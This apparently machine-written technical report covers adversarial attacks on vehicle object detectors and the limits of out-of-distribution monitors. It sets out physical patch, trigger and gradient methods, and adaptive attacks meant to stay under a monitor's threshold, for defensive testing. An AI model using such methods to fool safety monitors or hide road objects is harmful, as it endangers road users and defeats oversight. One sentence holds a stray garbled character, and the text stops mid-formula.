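# Adversarial attacks on camera-based object detectors in vehicles, and how far out-of-distribution monitors can detect them

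## Object detection by camera, and two ways an image can defeat it

Object detection means finding the objects in an image, drawing a box around each one and identifying its type. Driver-assistance systems and self-driving vehicles do this many times a second on the images from their cameras. The detector that does this is a neural network trained on large collections of labelled street scenes. The vehicle uses the detector's boxes to locate other cars, people and signs.

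Two kinds of image defeat such a network. The first kind differs from what the training images covered, for example because of thick fog, a new camera or an animal that nobody labelled. The second kind contains a change meant to make the detector miss a real object (a hiding attack), report one that is not there (a creation attack) or mislabel a real object (an alteration attack). *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of security problems, lists malicious patches among the things that can make a vehicle overlook or misclassify objects on the road.

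The usual way to flag unfamiliar scenes is with an out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor, which runs beside the object detector and reacts when an input looks unlike the training data. Whether it also flags deliberate attacks matters to anyone who has to build or approve one. Papers on the subject often call the monitor a "detector" too, but this report uses "monitor" to avoid confusion with the object detector.

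### One frame, from pixels to driving decision

This section uses the example of a frame 1,920 pixels wide and 1,024 high, processed by the detector that Redmon and Farhadi (2018) described in *YOLOv3*. The design is old, but its parts recur in most later ones, and *Poly-YOLO* (2020), a detector that matters for research on monitors, is based directly on it.

The frame first passes through the backbone, a stack of 53 layers, nearly all of them convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each place. The grid of places gets coarser over successive layers, while the list of numbers at each place, called features, gets longer. The feature space is the set of all values these features can take. Many detectors then have a "neck", which combines features from several resolutions, and a "head", which turns them into predictions.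 *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (2026) describes this structure for two current designs.

YOLOv3 predicts objects on three grids, whose square cells are 32, 16 and 8 pixels wide. For this frame, the grids have 1,920, 7,680 and 30,720 cells. The model predicts three boxes per cell, for a total of 120,960 candidates, the figure given in *Uncertainty Estimation in One-Stage Object Detection* (2019). Each candidate has four numbers for position and size, an objectness score for whether the box contains any object, and one score per class.

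Nearly all the candidate boxes are worthless. To discard them, the software multiplies each box's objectness score by its class score and drops the box if the product, called its confidence, is below a cut-off. A box with objectness 0.9 and a "pedestrian" score of 0.8 has a confidence of 0.72, so it survives a cut-off of 0.5. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the formula for the original YOLO with a third factor, the overlap between the predicted box and the true one. There is no true box on the road, so the network has to predict that overlap as part of its box score.

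The remaining boxes usually include several around the same pedestrian. To remove the duplicates, non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the boxes still left (Terven and Cordova-Esparza, 2023, *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision*). Most convolutional detectors still work this way, according to *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). Newer detectors, including YOLO26, don't need NMS because they are trained to give one prediction per object. RT-DETR, one of these newer detectors, makes 300 predictions for every frame, whatever the scene contains.

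A small drop in a candidate's score can remove a person from the detector's output if it takes the score below the cut-off. To hide the pedestrian, an attacker has to lower the confidence from 0.72 to below 0.5. Every overlapping candidate also has to fall below 0.5, because any that remained would replace the best one.

A tracker then links the boxes from successive frames into paths, and the planner, the software that chooses speed and direction, uses those paths to predict where everybody is going. An error in one frame may therefore have no effect on braking. But errors may also disrupt the stages after detection. *TrackFlood* (2026) describes an attack that overloads the tracker with boxes without changing the speed of the NMS-free detector that produces them.

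### Scoring a detector

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how closely a predicted box matches the true box. It is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If both boxes are 100 pixels by 100 and the predicted box is 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. At 50 pixels too far, the IoU falls to 0.33. Under a common rule, a predicted box is correct if its label is right and its IoU is at least 0.5.

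Suppose a test set contains three pedestrians and the detector returns four boxes. From most to least confident, the boxes are right, right, wrong (a post) and right. After each box, precision (the share of boxes so far that are right) is 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.75, and recall (the share of pedestrians found so far) is 0.33, 0.67, 0.67 and 1. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. In this example it equals the mean of the precision at the three correct boxes, (1 + 1 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.92. If the average precision for cars is 0.70, the mean average precision (mAP) over the two classes is 0.81. Hiding the third pedestrian completely would lower the average precision for pedestrians to 0.67.

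Two mAP figures are comparable only if they were calculated by the same rules. COCO, the most common benchmark, averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, as Terven and Cordova-Esparza explain. One version of YOLOv3 scores 33.0 by that rule and 57.9 if an IoU of 0.5 is enough. Redmon and Farhadi's more basic objection was that mAP depends only on the order of the boxes within each class. An attack that halved every confidence score in a test set would therefore leave mAP unchanged, although a vehicle with a fixed confidence cut-off of 0.5 would lose every box. So while a fall in mAP is good evidence that an attack works, an unchanged mAP is weaker evidence that the vehicle is safe.

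### Images that somebody has altered

An adversarial perturbation is a change, taken from some allowed set, that raises the detector's loss. The loss is the quantity that training pushes down: it measures how far the output lies from the correct answer. Write x for the image, y for the true boxes and labels, f for the detector with weights θ, L for the loss and S for the set of changes open to the attacker. The attacker then looks for

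$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; L\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y\big).$$

Training adjusts θ and holds the images fixed. The attacker holds θ fixed and adjusts the image.

Most of the theory of adversarial attacks comes from image classifiers, which give one label per image. *A survey on adversarial attacks and defenses for object detection* (Amirkhani, Karimi and Banitalebi-Dehkordi, 2022) attributes this to the simplicity of the task. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena et al., 2024), which surveys OOD inputs and attacks together, defines a successful attack on a classifier as one that changes the label. This definition doesn't work for a detector, because moving a box by one pixel already changes the output. Attacks on detectors are therefore defined in terms of the loss function. In the YOLO family, the loss has separate parts for the position of a box, the presence of an object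 and its class, and an attacker can target one part without the others. Hiding attacks mainly target presence, and alteration attacks mainly target class.

Everything else depends on S. The classic choice limits the change to every pixel:

$$S = \{\delta : |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every pixel value } i\}.$$

If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, the attacker can change the whole image but can't change any value by more than 8, which a person will hardly notice. To make such a change, the attacker usually needs access to the image after the camera has taken it.

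An adversarial patch reverses the bargain. The attacker gets one region and may put anything there:

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p,$$

where m is a mask that equals 1 inside the region and 0 outside, p is the pattern, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. A patch of 100 by 100 pixels covers half a percent of the example frame. Within it the colours can be as loud as the attacker likes, and the rest of the image stays untouched. Since nothing requires the pattern to be faint, somebody can print it and stick it on a van.

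A weak change across the whole frame and a strong change confined to a small part of it pose quite different problems for a monitor. A score averaged over the whole frame may respond to one but not the other.

### Images that training did not cover

A detector can fail without being attacked. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang et al., 2025) divides the natural causes by what has changed. In a semantic shift, the distribution of object types changes, typically because a new type appears. The paper's example is a kangaroo in front of a car whose training data came from cities. In a covariate shift, only the distribution of images changes, as when fog, night or a different camera alters how familiar cars and pedestrians look.

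The boundary between the two is not always clear. A car with a large bullbar could belong with the kangaroo or with the fog, depending on how finely the classes are defined. According to Karunanayake and colleagues, the vision system in the fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016 mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. The crash involved neither a new kind of object nor an attacker. "Out of distribution" therefore means little in a test unless its designers specify how the images differ from the training data.

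By the same definitions, an attack is also a covariate shift, since it changes the image but not the kinds of object in it. Karunanayake and colleagues classify it that way and distinguish it from fog by its malicious intent. Because intent can't be measured from pixels, a monitor can catch an attack only through some measurable trace that the attack leaves.

### Reading a monitor's results

A monitor computes one number for each input, the monitor score, and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. Many monitors compute this score from the detector's features. In *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2022) check each input as it arrives because proving in advance that a network behaves correctly on all inputs is infeasible for networks of industrial size.

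The ten images below, with invented scores, are enough to show how the usual measures work.

| Image | Type | Monitor score |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy fog | covariate shift | 0.90 |
| Night, different camera | covariate shift | 0.80 |
| Low sun on a wet road | ordinary | 0.65 |
| Kangaroo | semantic shift | 0.60 |
| Patch on a van | attack | 0.45 |
| Dense traffic | ordinary | 0.30 |
| Faint change to every pixel | attack | 0.25 |
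| Residential street | ordinary | 0.20 |
| Junction | ordinary | 0.15 |
| Empty road | ordinary | 0.10 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the monitor raises four alarms. Three are for the five abnormal images, a detection rate of 60%, and one is for the five ordinary images, a false alarm rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 also catches the patch without adding false alarms here, but the two rates generally rise together. With a camera running at ten frames a second, a 20% false alarm rate would mean two false alarms every second.

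AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) interpret it as the probability that an abnormal input scores higher than an ordinary one. The table gives 25 pairs of one abnormal and one ordinary image. The abnormal image scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 0.84, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

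FPR95 is the false alarm rate when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of abnormal inputs. With only five abnormal images, the monitor has to catch all five. This requires lowering the threshold to 0.25, at which two ordinary images also trigger false alarms, so FPR95 is 40%. Some researchers, including Karunanayake and colleagues, use the same name for the share of abnormal inputs the monitor misses when it accepts 95% of ordinary ones, which would be 60% in the table. FPR95 figures from two papers are therefore comparable only if both use the same definition.

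The overall AUROC of 0.84 can also mislead, because it pools natural shifts with attacks. The AUROC is 0.93 for the three natural shifts and 0.70 for the two attacks. At the threshold of 0.5, the monitor detects every natural shift but neither attack.

### Why a monitor for strange images might catch attacks

Some researchers hope that a monitor for abnormal images will also catch attacked images, since those are abnormal too. Hashemi and colleagues touch on this idea when they list noise "from an adversary" with sensor noise and unseen objects as examples of OOD input. Karunanayake and colleagues argue at more length for a single defence against both attacks and OOD inputs. They say that one mechanism takes fewer resources to run and is easier to maintain than two, and that a joint method could exploit patterns the two kinds of input may share. The savings are real if the method works, but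 they are not evidence that it does.

Spelled out, the hope rests on four claims:

1. Attacked inputs are rare under the training distribution.
2. This rarity shows in the detector's features.
3. The monitor's score measures it.
4. The attacker cannot avoid it.

Rarity is the most plausible of the four for faint perturbations, because no camera produces the particular pattern of tiny changes that an attacker's search finds. Karunanayake and colleagues place adversarial examples nearer to ordinary data than any other kind of shift, but an image can be close to a common one and still be very improbable. Patches are a harder case because streets are full of posters, stickers and printed vans, so a garish rectangle on a vehicle may not be rare.

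A successful attack must change some of the features, because the detector computes its boxes only from them. But the new values need not be unusual. If an attack makes the features around a pedestrian resemble those of bare pavement, they are wrong for that place but common in the training data.

The score may miss even images that really are rare. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a leading model for estimating how probable an image is on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. They found that it could rate photographs of house numbers as more probable than CIFAR-10's own images, even though house numbers are clearly unlike the training data.

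The last claim differs from the others because it concerns what an attacker can do. It holds only if the allowed set S contains no change, or none that an attacker could find, that both misleads the detector and keeps the monitor score under the threshold. An attack designed without regard to the monitor cannot test this, however reliably the monitor catches it. A proper test can use ordinary tools. Karunanayake and colleagues describe attacks that follow the gradient of the OOD score instead of the gradient of the loss. The gradient of the OOD score is the direction in which a small change to the pixels moves that score fastest. Against a vehicle, an attacker would have to mislead the detector and keep the monitor score under the threshold at the same time.

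## Choosing which attacks to test

A monitor's measured detection rate depends heavily on which attacks the tester chooses. If they are all crude, the monitor will look better than it is. Also, a test limited to pixel changes that no outsider could make on a road will show little about how well the monitor detects stickers. Security engineers therefore start from a threat model, a written statement of what the attacker wants and knows, and where they can interfere.

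The attacks below are ready-made, and their designers targeted the detector without considering a monitor. An adaptive attack uses the same mathematics but also targets the monitor.

### Goal, knowledge and channel

Most published attacks try to hide, create or alter an object, but an attack can also flood the system with so many boxes that later software can't keep up. One place this can happen is non-maximum suppression (NMS). If none of the boxes overlap, NMS has to compare every pair, which means 1,225 comparisons for 50 boxes and about 12.5 million for 5,000. *Out-of-Bounding-Box Triggers* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) cites one attack that exploits NMS, called Phantom Sponges. A detector without NMS avoids these comparisons, but TrackFlood shows that an attack can flood the tracker instead.

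A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can calculate how each pixel affects the loss. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights, but can build the attack on a different network and hope that it transfers, or send the target many slightly different images and watch its scores. SimBA, which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, takes the second approach. It picks a random direction, tries a small step of size s forwards or backwards, and keeps the one that lowers the score of the true class. The directions are all perpendicular to one another, so after T steps the total change has a length of at most s√T.

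The channel is the point at which the attacker alters the image. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, point out that early attacks assumed free access to the pixels, which in a vehicle means control of the camera or of the software that receives its images. They considered it more realistic to assume that the attacker can change only the scene, for example with a poster or a sticker. Light is a third channel. Lin and colleagues cite attacks that use shadows and reflected light, and electromagnetic interference with the sensor would belong in the same group.

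The most likely attack on a public road is probably a printed pattern made with full knowledge of some detector, though not necessarily the one in the passing car. The weights of many detectors are public, and the attacker never has to touch the vehicle. A pattern made for one detector can also work well enough on others. In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) made patterns with white-box access and tested them on three other detectors as black boxes. The best success rates were 90% indoors and 72% outdoors.

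Pixel changes in the data stream are less plausible, because anyone who can rewrite frames inside a vehicle has already broken into it and could do damage in simpler ways. They still belong in a test because a tester can repeat them exactly and see how the monitor responds to an attack that printing, distance or blur hasn't weakened. Trial and error makes little sense against a car that passes in seconds and doesn't give the attacker its detector's scores, but an attacker could run the trials in a workshop on software taken from a similar car and print the result. Attacks that use light leave no evidence on the sign, but they depend on the weather, the time of day and the distance.

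A usable threat model defines the allowed set S and what counts as a successful attack, which a用 phrase like "robust to adversarial patches" does not. For example, a threat model could be "The attacker knows the detector's weights, can put up one printed sheet of at most one square metre beside a junction, and wants the detector to miss the stop sign in most frames between 25 metres and 5 metres."

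### What each goal changes in the detector

Choi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, give a formula for the objectness loss of YOLOv4, the part of its loss that concerns the presence of an object. In slightly simplified form, it is

$$L_{obj} = -\sum_{k \in O} \log C_k \;-\; \lambda \sum_{k \in B} \log (1 - C_k),$$

where C_k is the objectness score of candidate box k, O is the set of candidates on real objects, B is the set on background, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Training pushes the scores in O towards 1 and those in B towards 0.

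A hiding attack lowers scores in O. A creation attack has to raise at least one score in B and then a class score, because the cut-off applies to their product. The search used by Eykholt and colleagues first raised a box's objectness until it passed 0.2, then raised the probability of "stop sign". Their software kept any box with a product above 0.1, so a class probability above 0.5 was enough. Alteration attacks target the class loss rather than objectness. To flood the system, an attacker raises as many scores in B as possible, preferably in places that don't overlap, since NMS would delete duplicates.

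Hiding is harder than fooling a classifier because a single surviving candidate keeps the object visible. If c_k is the confidence of candidate k and τ is the cut-off, hiding an object means achieving

$$\max_{k \in K} \; c_k(x') < \tau,$$

where K contains every candidate that matches the object. Eykholt and colleagues minimised this maximum directly, over all 1,805 candidates that YOLOv2 produces from a grid of 19 by 19 cells with five boxes each.

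Suppose 20 candidates cover a pedestrian and a pattern suppresses each with a probability of 95%. If the outcomes were independent, the pattern would hide the pedestrian in only 36% of frames. The real figure should be higher, because neighbouring candidates share most of their features and tend to be suppressed together. A creation attack, by contrast, needs only one candidate to succeed. Whether an alteration attack must change every candidate depends on the software. If NMS runs separately for each class, a surviving "stop sign" box stays in the output next to the false "speed limit" box.

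### Faint changes to every pixel

The simplest white-box attack follows from a straight-line approximation. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For a small change δ, the loss rises by about

$$g \cdot \delta = \sum_i g_i \delta_i .$$

If no pixel value may change by more than ε, this sum is largest when every value moves by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient. The result is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced:

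$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x;\theta),y)\big).$$

A hypothetical example shows why such a faint change can have a large effect. A colour frame of 1,920 by 1,024 pixels has about 5.9 million values. Suppose the loss gradient for each value has a size of one ten-millionth, and ε is 8. FGSM then raises the loss by about 4.7. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically changing the loss by only about 0.002. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues that the success of a method that needs so little computation is evidence that neural networks behave too much like linear functions.

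*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes a targeted form of FGSM alongside the untargeted one. The attacker replaces the true answer y with a desired answer and subtracts the step to reduce the loss for the desired answer. For a detector, the desired answer could be a street with no pedestrian.

The approximation holds only near the original image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

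$$x_{j+1} = \Pi_S\big(x_j + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_j;\theta),y))\big).$$

Here α is the step size, and Π_S brings the image back into the allowed set by clipping any value that differs from the original by more than ε. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that FGSM's designers prioritized speed over finding the best possible attack, and that the repeated version gives better results.

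But more steps don't guarantee a stronger attack in a particular test. Chen and colleagues tried Auto-PGD, a version that adjusts its own step size, on two systems. In OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system, it caused an average error of 34 metres in the estimated distance to a car less than 20 metres ahead, against 18 metres for FGSM and 0.3 for random noise. For a YOLOv8 stop-sign detector the order reversed, with an mAP of 95% under Auto-PGD, 73% under FGSM and 70% under random noise. Chen and colleagues link the weak result to this detector having only one class to find. But when random noise does more harm than an optimised attack, a tester should first check the attack's loss function and settings. A monitor tested on those Auto-PGD images would be tested against an attack that barely affects the detector.

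Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, were among the first to attack detectors systematically. Their method, Dense Adversary Generation, gives each candidate region n a wrong label l′_n and minimises

$$\sum_n \big[f_{l_n}(x+\delta) - f_{l'_n}(x+\delta)\big],$$

where f_l is the network's score for label l on that region and l_n is the true label. At each step it ignores the regions that it has already fooled.

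Xie and colleagues tested their attack on Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them. Changing the image also changed the proposals, and the network could still classify the new ones correctly. They therefore attacked about 3,000 overlapping proposals per image instead of about 300, so that any new proposal would lie close to an attacked one. On one version of the detector, mAP fell from 69.1% to 5.9%.

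As a control, they also shuffled the values of each perturbation at random and added it to the image again. The amount of noise was the same, but mAP hardly changed, at 68.7%. Later tests should include this control for monitors as well as detectors. If a monitor gives the shuffled noise the same score as the attack, it is responding to the amount of noise, and it may raise false alarms on a grainy night image that the detector handles well.

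### The objectness attack on YOLO

Many attacks after Dense Adversary Generation also targeted the class loss, sometimes with the location loss added. Choi and Tian tested attacks on objectness instead, using YOLOv4 and two sets of street images. KITTI, recorded from a car, has labels for cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and COCO_traffic contains the eight COCO classes that matter on roads. Their PGD attacks used ten steps. The table gives the mAP that remained at ε = 8.

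| Loss attacked | KITTI, FGSM | KITTI, PGD | COCO_traffic, FGSM | COCO_traffic, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 80.1 | 80.1 | 66.1 | 66.1 |
| Location | 69.7 | 69.4 | 62.8 | 62.9 |
| Class | 70.5 | 70.5 | 62.9 | 62.5 |
| All three together | 58.1 | 24.6 | 53.8 | 19.2 |
| Objectness | 52.8 | 24.3 | 53.7 | 19.0 |

A PGD attack on objectness cut the KITTI figure to 37.5 even at ε = 2, a perturbation too small to see. Choi and Tian's explanation is that a box's position and class both depend on the network's estimate of whether an object is there.

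The objectness attack's reported gains in effectiveness, 45.17% on KITTI and 43.50% on COCO_traffic, are differences in percentage points of mAP between it and the better of the two attacks on a single other loss. Its advantage over PGD on the whole loss is less than half a point. So objectness accounts for nearly all the damage, but an attacker who used YOLO's full loss would do about as much. A tester who attacks only the class loss will badly underestimate the threat.

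The objectness attack also does more than hide objects. Raising L_obj both lowers scores on objects and raises them on background, and the example images show many false boxes. The fall in mAP doesn't separate the two effects. The difference could matter a great deal for a monitor, because dozens of phantom cars may disturb the features across the whole frame, while one missing pedestrian may disturb very little. A hiding test should therefore minimise only the chosen object's confidence and count how often the object disappears at the vehicle's own confidence cut-off.

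Choi and Tian also trained detectors on attacked images. On KITTI, with ε = 4, this raised mAP under the objectness attack from 28.4 to 49.4 at best, still far below the 80.1 that the normally trained detector reached on clean images. A detector trained this way would therefore still make many errors under attack for a monitor to catch.

### Patterns that must work from many viewpoints

A change calculated for one frame is of little use on a poster, since the next frame shows the poster larger and from another angle. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation. Instead of maximising the loss on one image, the attacker maximises its average over many images and viewing conditions:

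$$\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,t}\Big[L\big(f(A(p,x,t);\theta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

In this formula, p is the pattern, t is a random transformation such as a rotation or a change in size or brightness, and A pastes the transformed pattern into image x. The search keeps drawing new images and transformations, follows the gradient as PGD does, and clips the pattern to valid image colours. The resulting pattern doesn't depend on any one scene.

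Printing adds further constraints. Eykholt and colleagues penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce. They also penalised sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, because a camera loses fine detail at a distance. Printed attacks are therefore usually smoother than digital ones, so a monitor that recognises attacks by their pixel-level noise may do well in digital tests but miss printed ones.

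In 2017 it was unclear whether physical attacks could work against a detector. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) describes a simulated drive past printed signs, and the results suggested that YOLO was very hard to fool. By then, Evtimov and others had made stop signs that fooled a classifier, but *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that these signs failed against YOLO and Faster R-CNN. The classifier had received an image already cropped to the sign, while a detector has to find the sign, at any size and angle.

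Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues later fooled detectors with altered stop signs. Their first patterns stopped working when the sign moved within the image, so they added random positions and rotations to the search for a pattern. Outdoors, YOLOv2 then missed a stop sign covered by their poster in 72.5% of 215 video frames, and one with two stickers in 63.5% of 230. On Faster R-CNN, which they had not used in making the patterns, the figures fell to 40.2% and 18.9%. There are no matching counts for an unaltered sign, so the detectors might have missed it in some of those frames anyway. The recordings also began only 30 feet from the sign. Their creation attack, which they called preliminary, produced false stop sign detections on walls and cupboards in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video.

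*Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) credits the 2018 stop-sign work with the first physical patch against object detectors. *ShapeShifter* (2018) used expectation over transformation for a targeted attack on Faster R-CNN. Its search varied the sign's brightness, perspective, rotation and size, according to *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023).

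The other well-known attack of 2018, *DPatch* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), has held up less well in later tests. It placed a 40-by-40-pixel patch in the corner of each image and reportedly cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 75.1% to about 1%. A patch made on YOLO had nearly the same effect on Faster R-CNN. But Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, noticed that the method did not clip pixel values to the valid range, so the patches contained colours that no image can have. On YOLOv3, DPatch's method cut mAP from 55.4% to 9.2% without clipping but only to 39.6% with it. The test with clipping also varied the patch's position, size and brightness, so clipping may not account for the whole difference.

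Lee and Kolter also explained why DPatch's objective was weak. It optimised the patch to be detected, but a detector can find the patch and the cars around it at the same time. They maximised the loss on the true objects instead, which brought mAP down to 13.8%. At the confidence cut-off of 0.5 normally used for live video, mAP fell from 40.9% to 7.2%. They then printed the patch on ordinary paper and held it in front of a webcam, where it suppressed the detection of objects it didn't touch. The patch worked less well on distant objects. It was also large, and in the example frame of 1,920 by 1,024 pixels the digital version would be a square of roughly 270 to 400 pixels a side.

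### Triggers outside the object's box

People may remove a patch from a stop sign, and the sign is an obvious place for a monitor to check. Lin and colleagues (2024) therefore put their pattern, which they call a trigger, next to the sign. This makes the attack harder because the sign's own features remain in the image.

They combined three terms. The first lowers the confidence of the most confident stop-sign box, as in the 2018 attack, and the last keeps the pattern smooth. Between them stands a term called feature guidance:

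$$L_{FG} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,\lVert z(x') - z(x_{mask}) \rVert_2\,\big],$$

where z gives the features in the detector's neck, x′ is the image with the trigger, and x_mask is the same image with a grey rectangle over the sign. Minimising this term makes the features resemble those of a scene in which the detector can't see a sign.

On 500 test images from COCO, the best triggers hid the sign from YOLOv3 in 66.6% of images and from YOLOv5 in 58.6%. Lee and Kolter's method reached 24.0% and 6.7% in the same position. Most of the improvement came from changes other than feature guidance. Without feature guidance, the best results were still 64.8% and 52.6%, and under some settings adding it made the attack worse.

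Lin and colleagues then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a trigger fixed below the sign. During the nine-second approach, YOLOv3 missed the sign 58.9% of the time with the full method and 36.7% with ordinary PGD. Without a trigger, it detected the sign throughout. They had to make a new trigger for the simulator because its images differed too much from COCO's. A printed version worked best at close range and from straight ahead, and stopped working at about 50 degrees to either side. These tests do not show whether such patterns would still work on moving or commercial vehicles.

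Feature guidance affects whether attacked images have the unusual features that some monitors rely on. The hiding attack of Zhao and colleagues also works on the hidden layers, but in the opposite direction, pushing features as far as possible from those of the untouched sign. They report success rates of up to 92.4%, at distances of 1 to 25 metres and angles of up to 60 degrees. A monitor that measures distance from ordinary features has a fair chance of detecting this attack, but less chance of detecting one that pulls features towards those of an empty scene. A street with a grey rectangle in it is slightly odd, which could help the monitor, but an attacker could instead use a photograph of the same junction without the sign, and the target features would then be ordinary. Neither attack took a monitor into account, but testing only the one by Zhao and colleagues could make a feature-based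 monitor look better than it is.

### A set of test attacks

These experiments tested detectors from YOLOv2 to YOLOv8, as well as Faster R-CNN, and nearly all of them use non-maximum suppression (NMS) to remove duplicate predictions. If a newer detector gives only one prediction per object, an attacker has fewer duplicates to suppress, which might make objects easier to hide. A tester should therefore rebuild each attack for the detector in the vehicle instead of reusing old patterns.

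The set below covers the goals and channels with little overlap. It includes two controls that aren't attacks, because an alarm on an attacked image is weak evidence that the monitor detected the attack if harmless noise or any poster also sets it off.

| Test | Goal | Knowledge and channel | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled perturbation, as in Xie and colleagues | none (control) | pixels | Whether the monitor reacts to noise that does no harm |
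| Ordinary poster of the same size as the patch | none (control) | print | Whether the monitor raises false alarms on everyday street clutter |
| FGSM | any | white-box, pixels | A quick first check, with a full-strength change to nearly every pixel but limited damage |
| PGD on objectness, as in Choi and Tian | hiding and creation together | white-box, pixels | Severe damage across the frame from a faint change |
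| PGD on one object's confidence | hiding | white-box, pixels | Whether the monitor notices one missing object in an otherwise normal frame |
| PGD on the class loss | alteration | white-box, pixels | Whether it notices a wrong label on a correctly placed box |
| Poster or stickers on the object, as in Eykholt and colleagues | hiding | white-box, print | A strong change in a small region, seen from many viewpoints |
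| Printed pattern on a blank wall | creation | white-box, print | Whether it questions a convincing object that isn't there |
| Trigger beside the object, as in Lin and colleagues | hiding | white-box, print | Whether it catches an attack that imitates the features of an empty scene |
| The same printed patterns, made on another detector | hiding or creation | black-box, print | The attacker who has never seen the vehicle's network |
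| Projected light or shadow on a sign | hiding or alteration | either, light | A change that resembles natural variation in lighting |
| Mass of false boxes | flooding | white-box, pixels | Whether the alarm comes before the tracker falls behind |

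## Judging which attacks matter on the road

Missing a stop sign in one frame does no harm if the car still stops. To cause a dangerous manoeuvre, an attack has to work at the distance where the vehicle must decide to brake, and keep working until the tracker drops the object. It may also have to work against a network the attacker has never seen, and succeed even when lidar or radar still detects the object. An attack that falls short of any of these requirements can help to test a monitor, but detecting it is little evidence of safety.

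### How long an attack has to last

Trackers keep an object through short gaps in detection, because even a good detector sometimes misses one. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) took tracking settings from two driving systems and one research paper for *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* Autoware drops an object after 5 missed frames in a row, Baidu Apollo after 6, and the research tracker after 40.

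Suppose that a hiding attack succeeds in 70% of frames, that every frame is an independent draw, and that the tracker drops an object after ten misses. The chance that the attack lasts through a given ten frames is

$$0.7^{10} \approx 0.028,$$

or about 3%. For six frames the figure is 12%, and for 40 it is less than one in a million.

The 3% applies to a single block of ten frames. A car that films the sign for five seconds at 20 frames a second has 100 frames, and the chance that they include at least one run of ten misses is about 58%. The timing of the run also matters, since a car that loses the sign at 40 metres may find it again at 30. Finding it again can be difficult, because Apollo starts a track only after four detections in a row. If the attack hides the sign in 70% of frames, the chance of detecting it in all four of a given four frames is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. This rule protects the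 car from false objects, but it also helps an attacker who hides the sign from the beginning.

Treating frames as independent is a poor assumption because successive frames are nearly the same picture. At 30 mph and 20 frames a second, the car moves 67 centimetres between frames, so a pattern that fools the detector in one frame will probably fool it in the next. If a fooled frame has a 95% chance of being followed by another, and the overall success rate is still 70%, the chance that the attack fools the detector ten frames in a row is 0.7 × 0.95⁹, or 44%. With the same 70% rate, that chance would be 3% if frames were independent and 70% if all ten always succeeded or failed together.

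Clustering affects the monitor too. A monitor has ten chances to detect an attack that lasts ten frames, but if it misses the attack in the first frame, it will probably miss it in the other nine.

### Distance and braking

Wang, Luo and colleagues measured how much information is lost by reporting only an average success rate. They printed stop signs altered by three published attacks and filmed them from a driver's lane at distances of 4 to 45 metres. For five pairings of attack and detector, they recorded how often the detector missed the sign in each of nine distance ranges. They then simulated a car with a tracker, a planner and brakes, and randomly deleted the sign from the detector's output at the measured rates. The car made ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

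In the most successful of the five pairings, the 2018 stop-sign attack of Eykholt and colleagues hid the sign from YOLOv2 an average of 71.2% of the time across the distance ranges. Yet none of the five made the car cross the stop line in any run. The detection rates for the most successful pairing were as follows.

| Distance from the sign | Untouched sign detected | Altered sign detected |
|---|---|---|
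| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m (four ranges) | 0% | 0% |

Beyond 20 metres, the detector couldn't find the sign even without the attack. If every missed detection counts as a success, an untouched sign would have a "success rate" of 66.4%, so the attack added less than five percentage points. It made a difference only within ten metres of the sign.

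By then it is usually too late to matter. A car travelling at speed v that can slow down at a rate a needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

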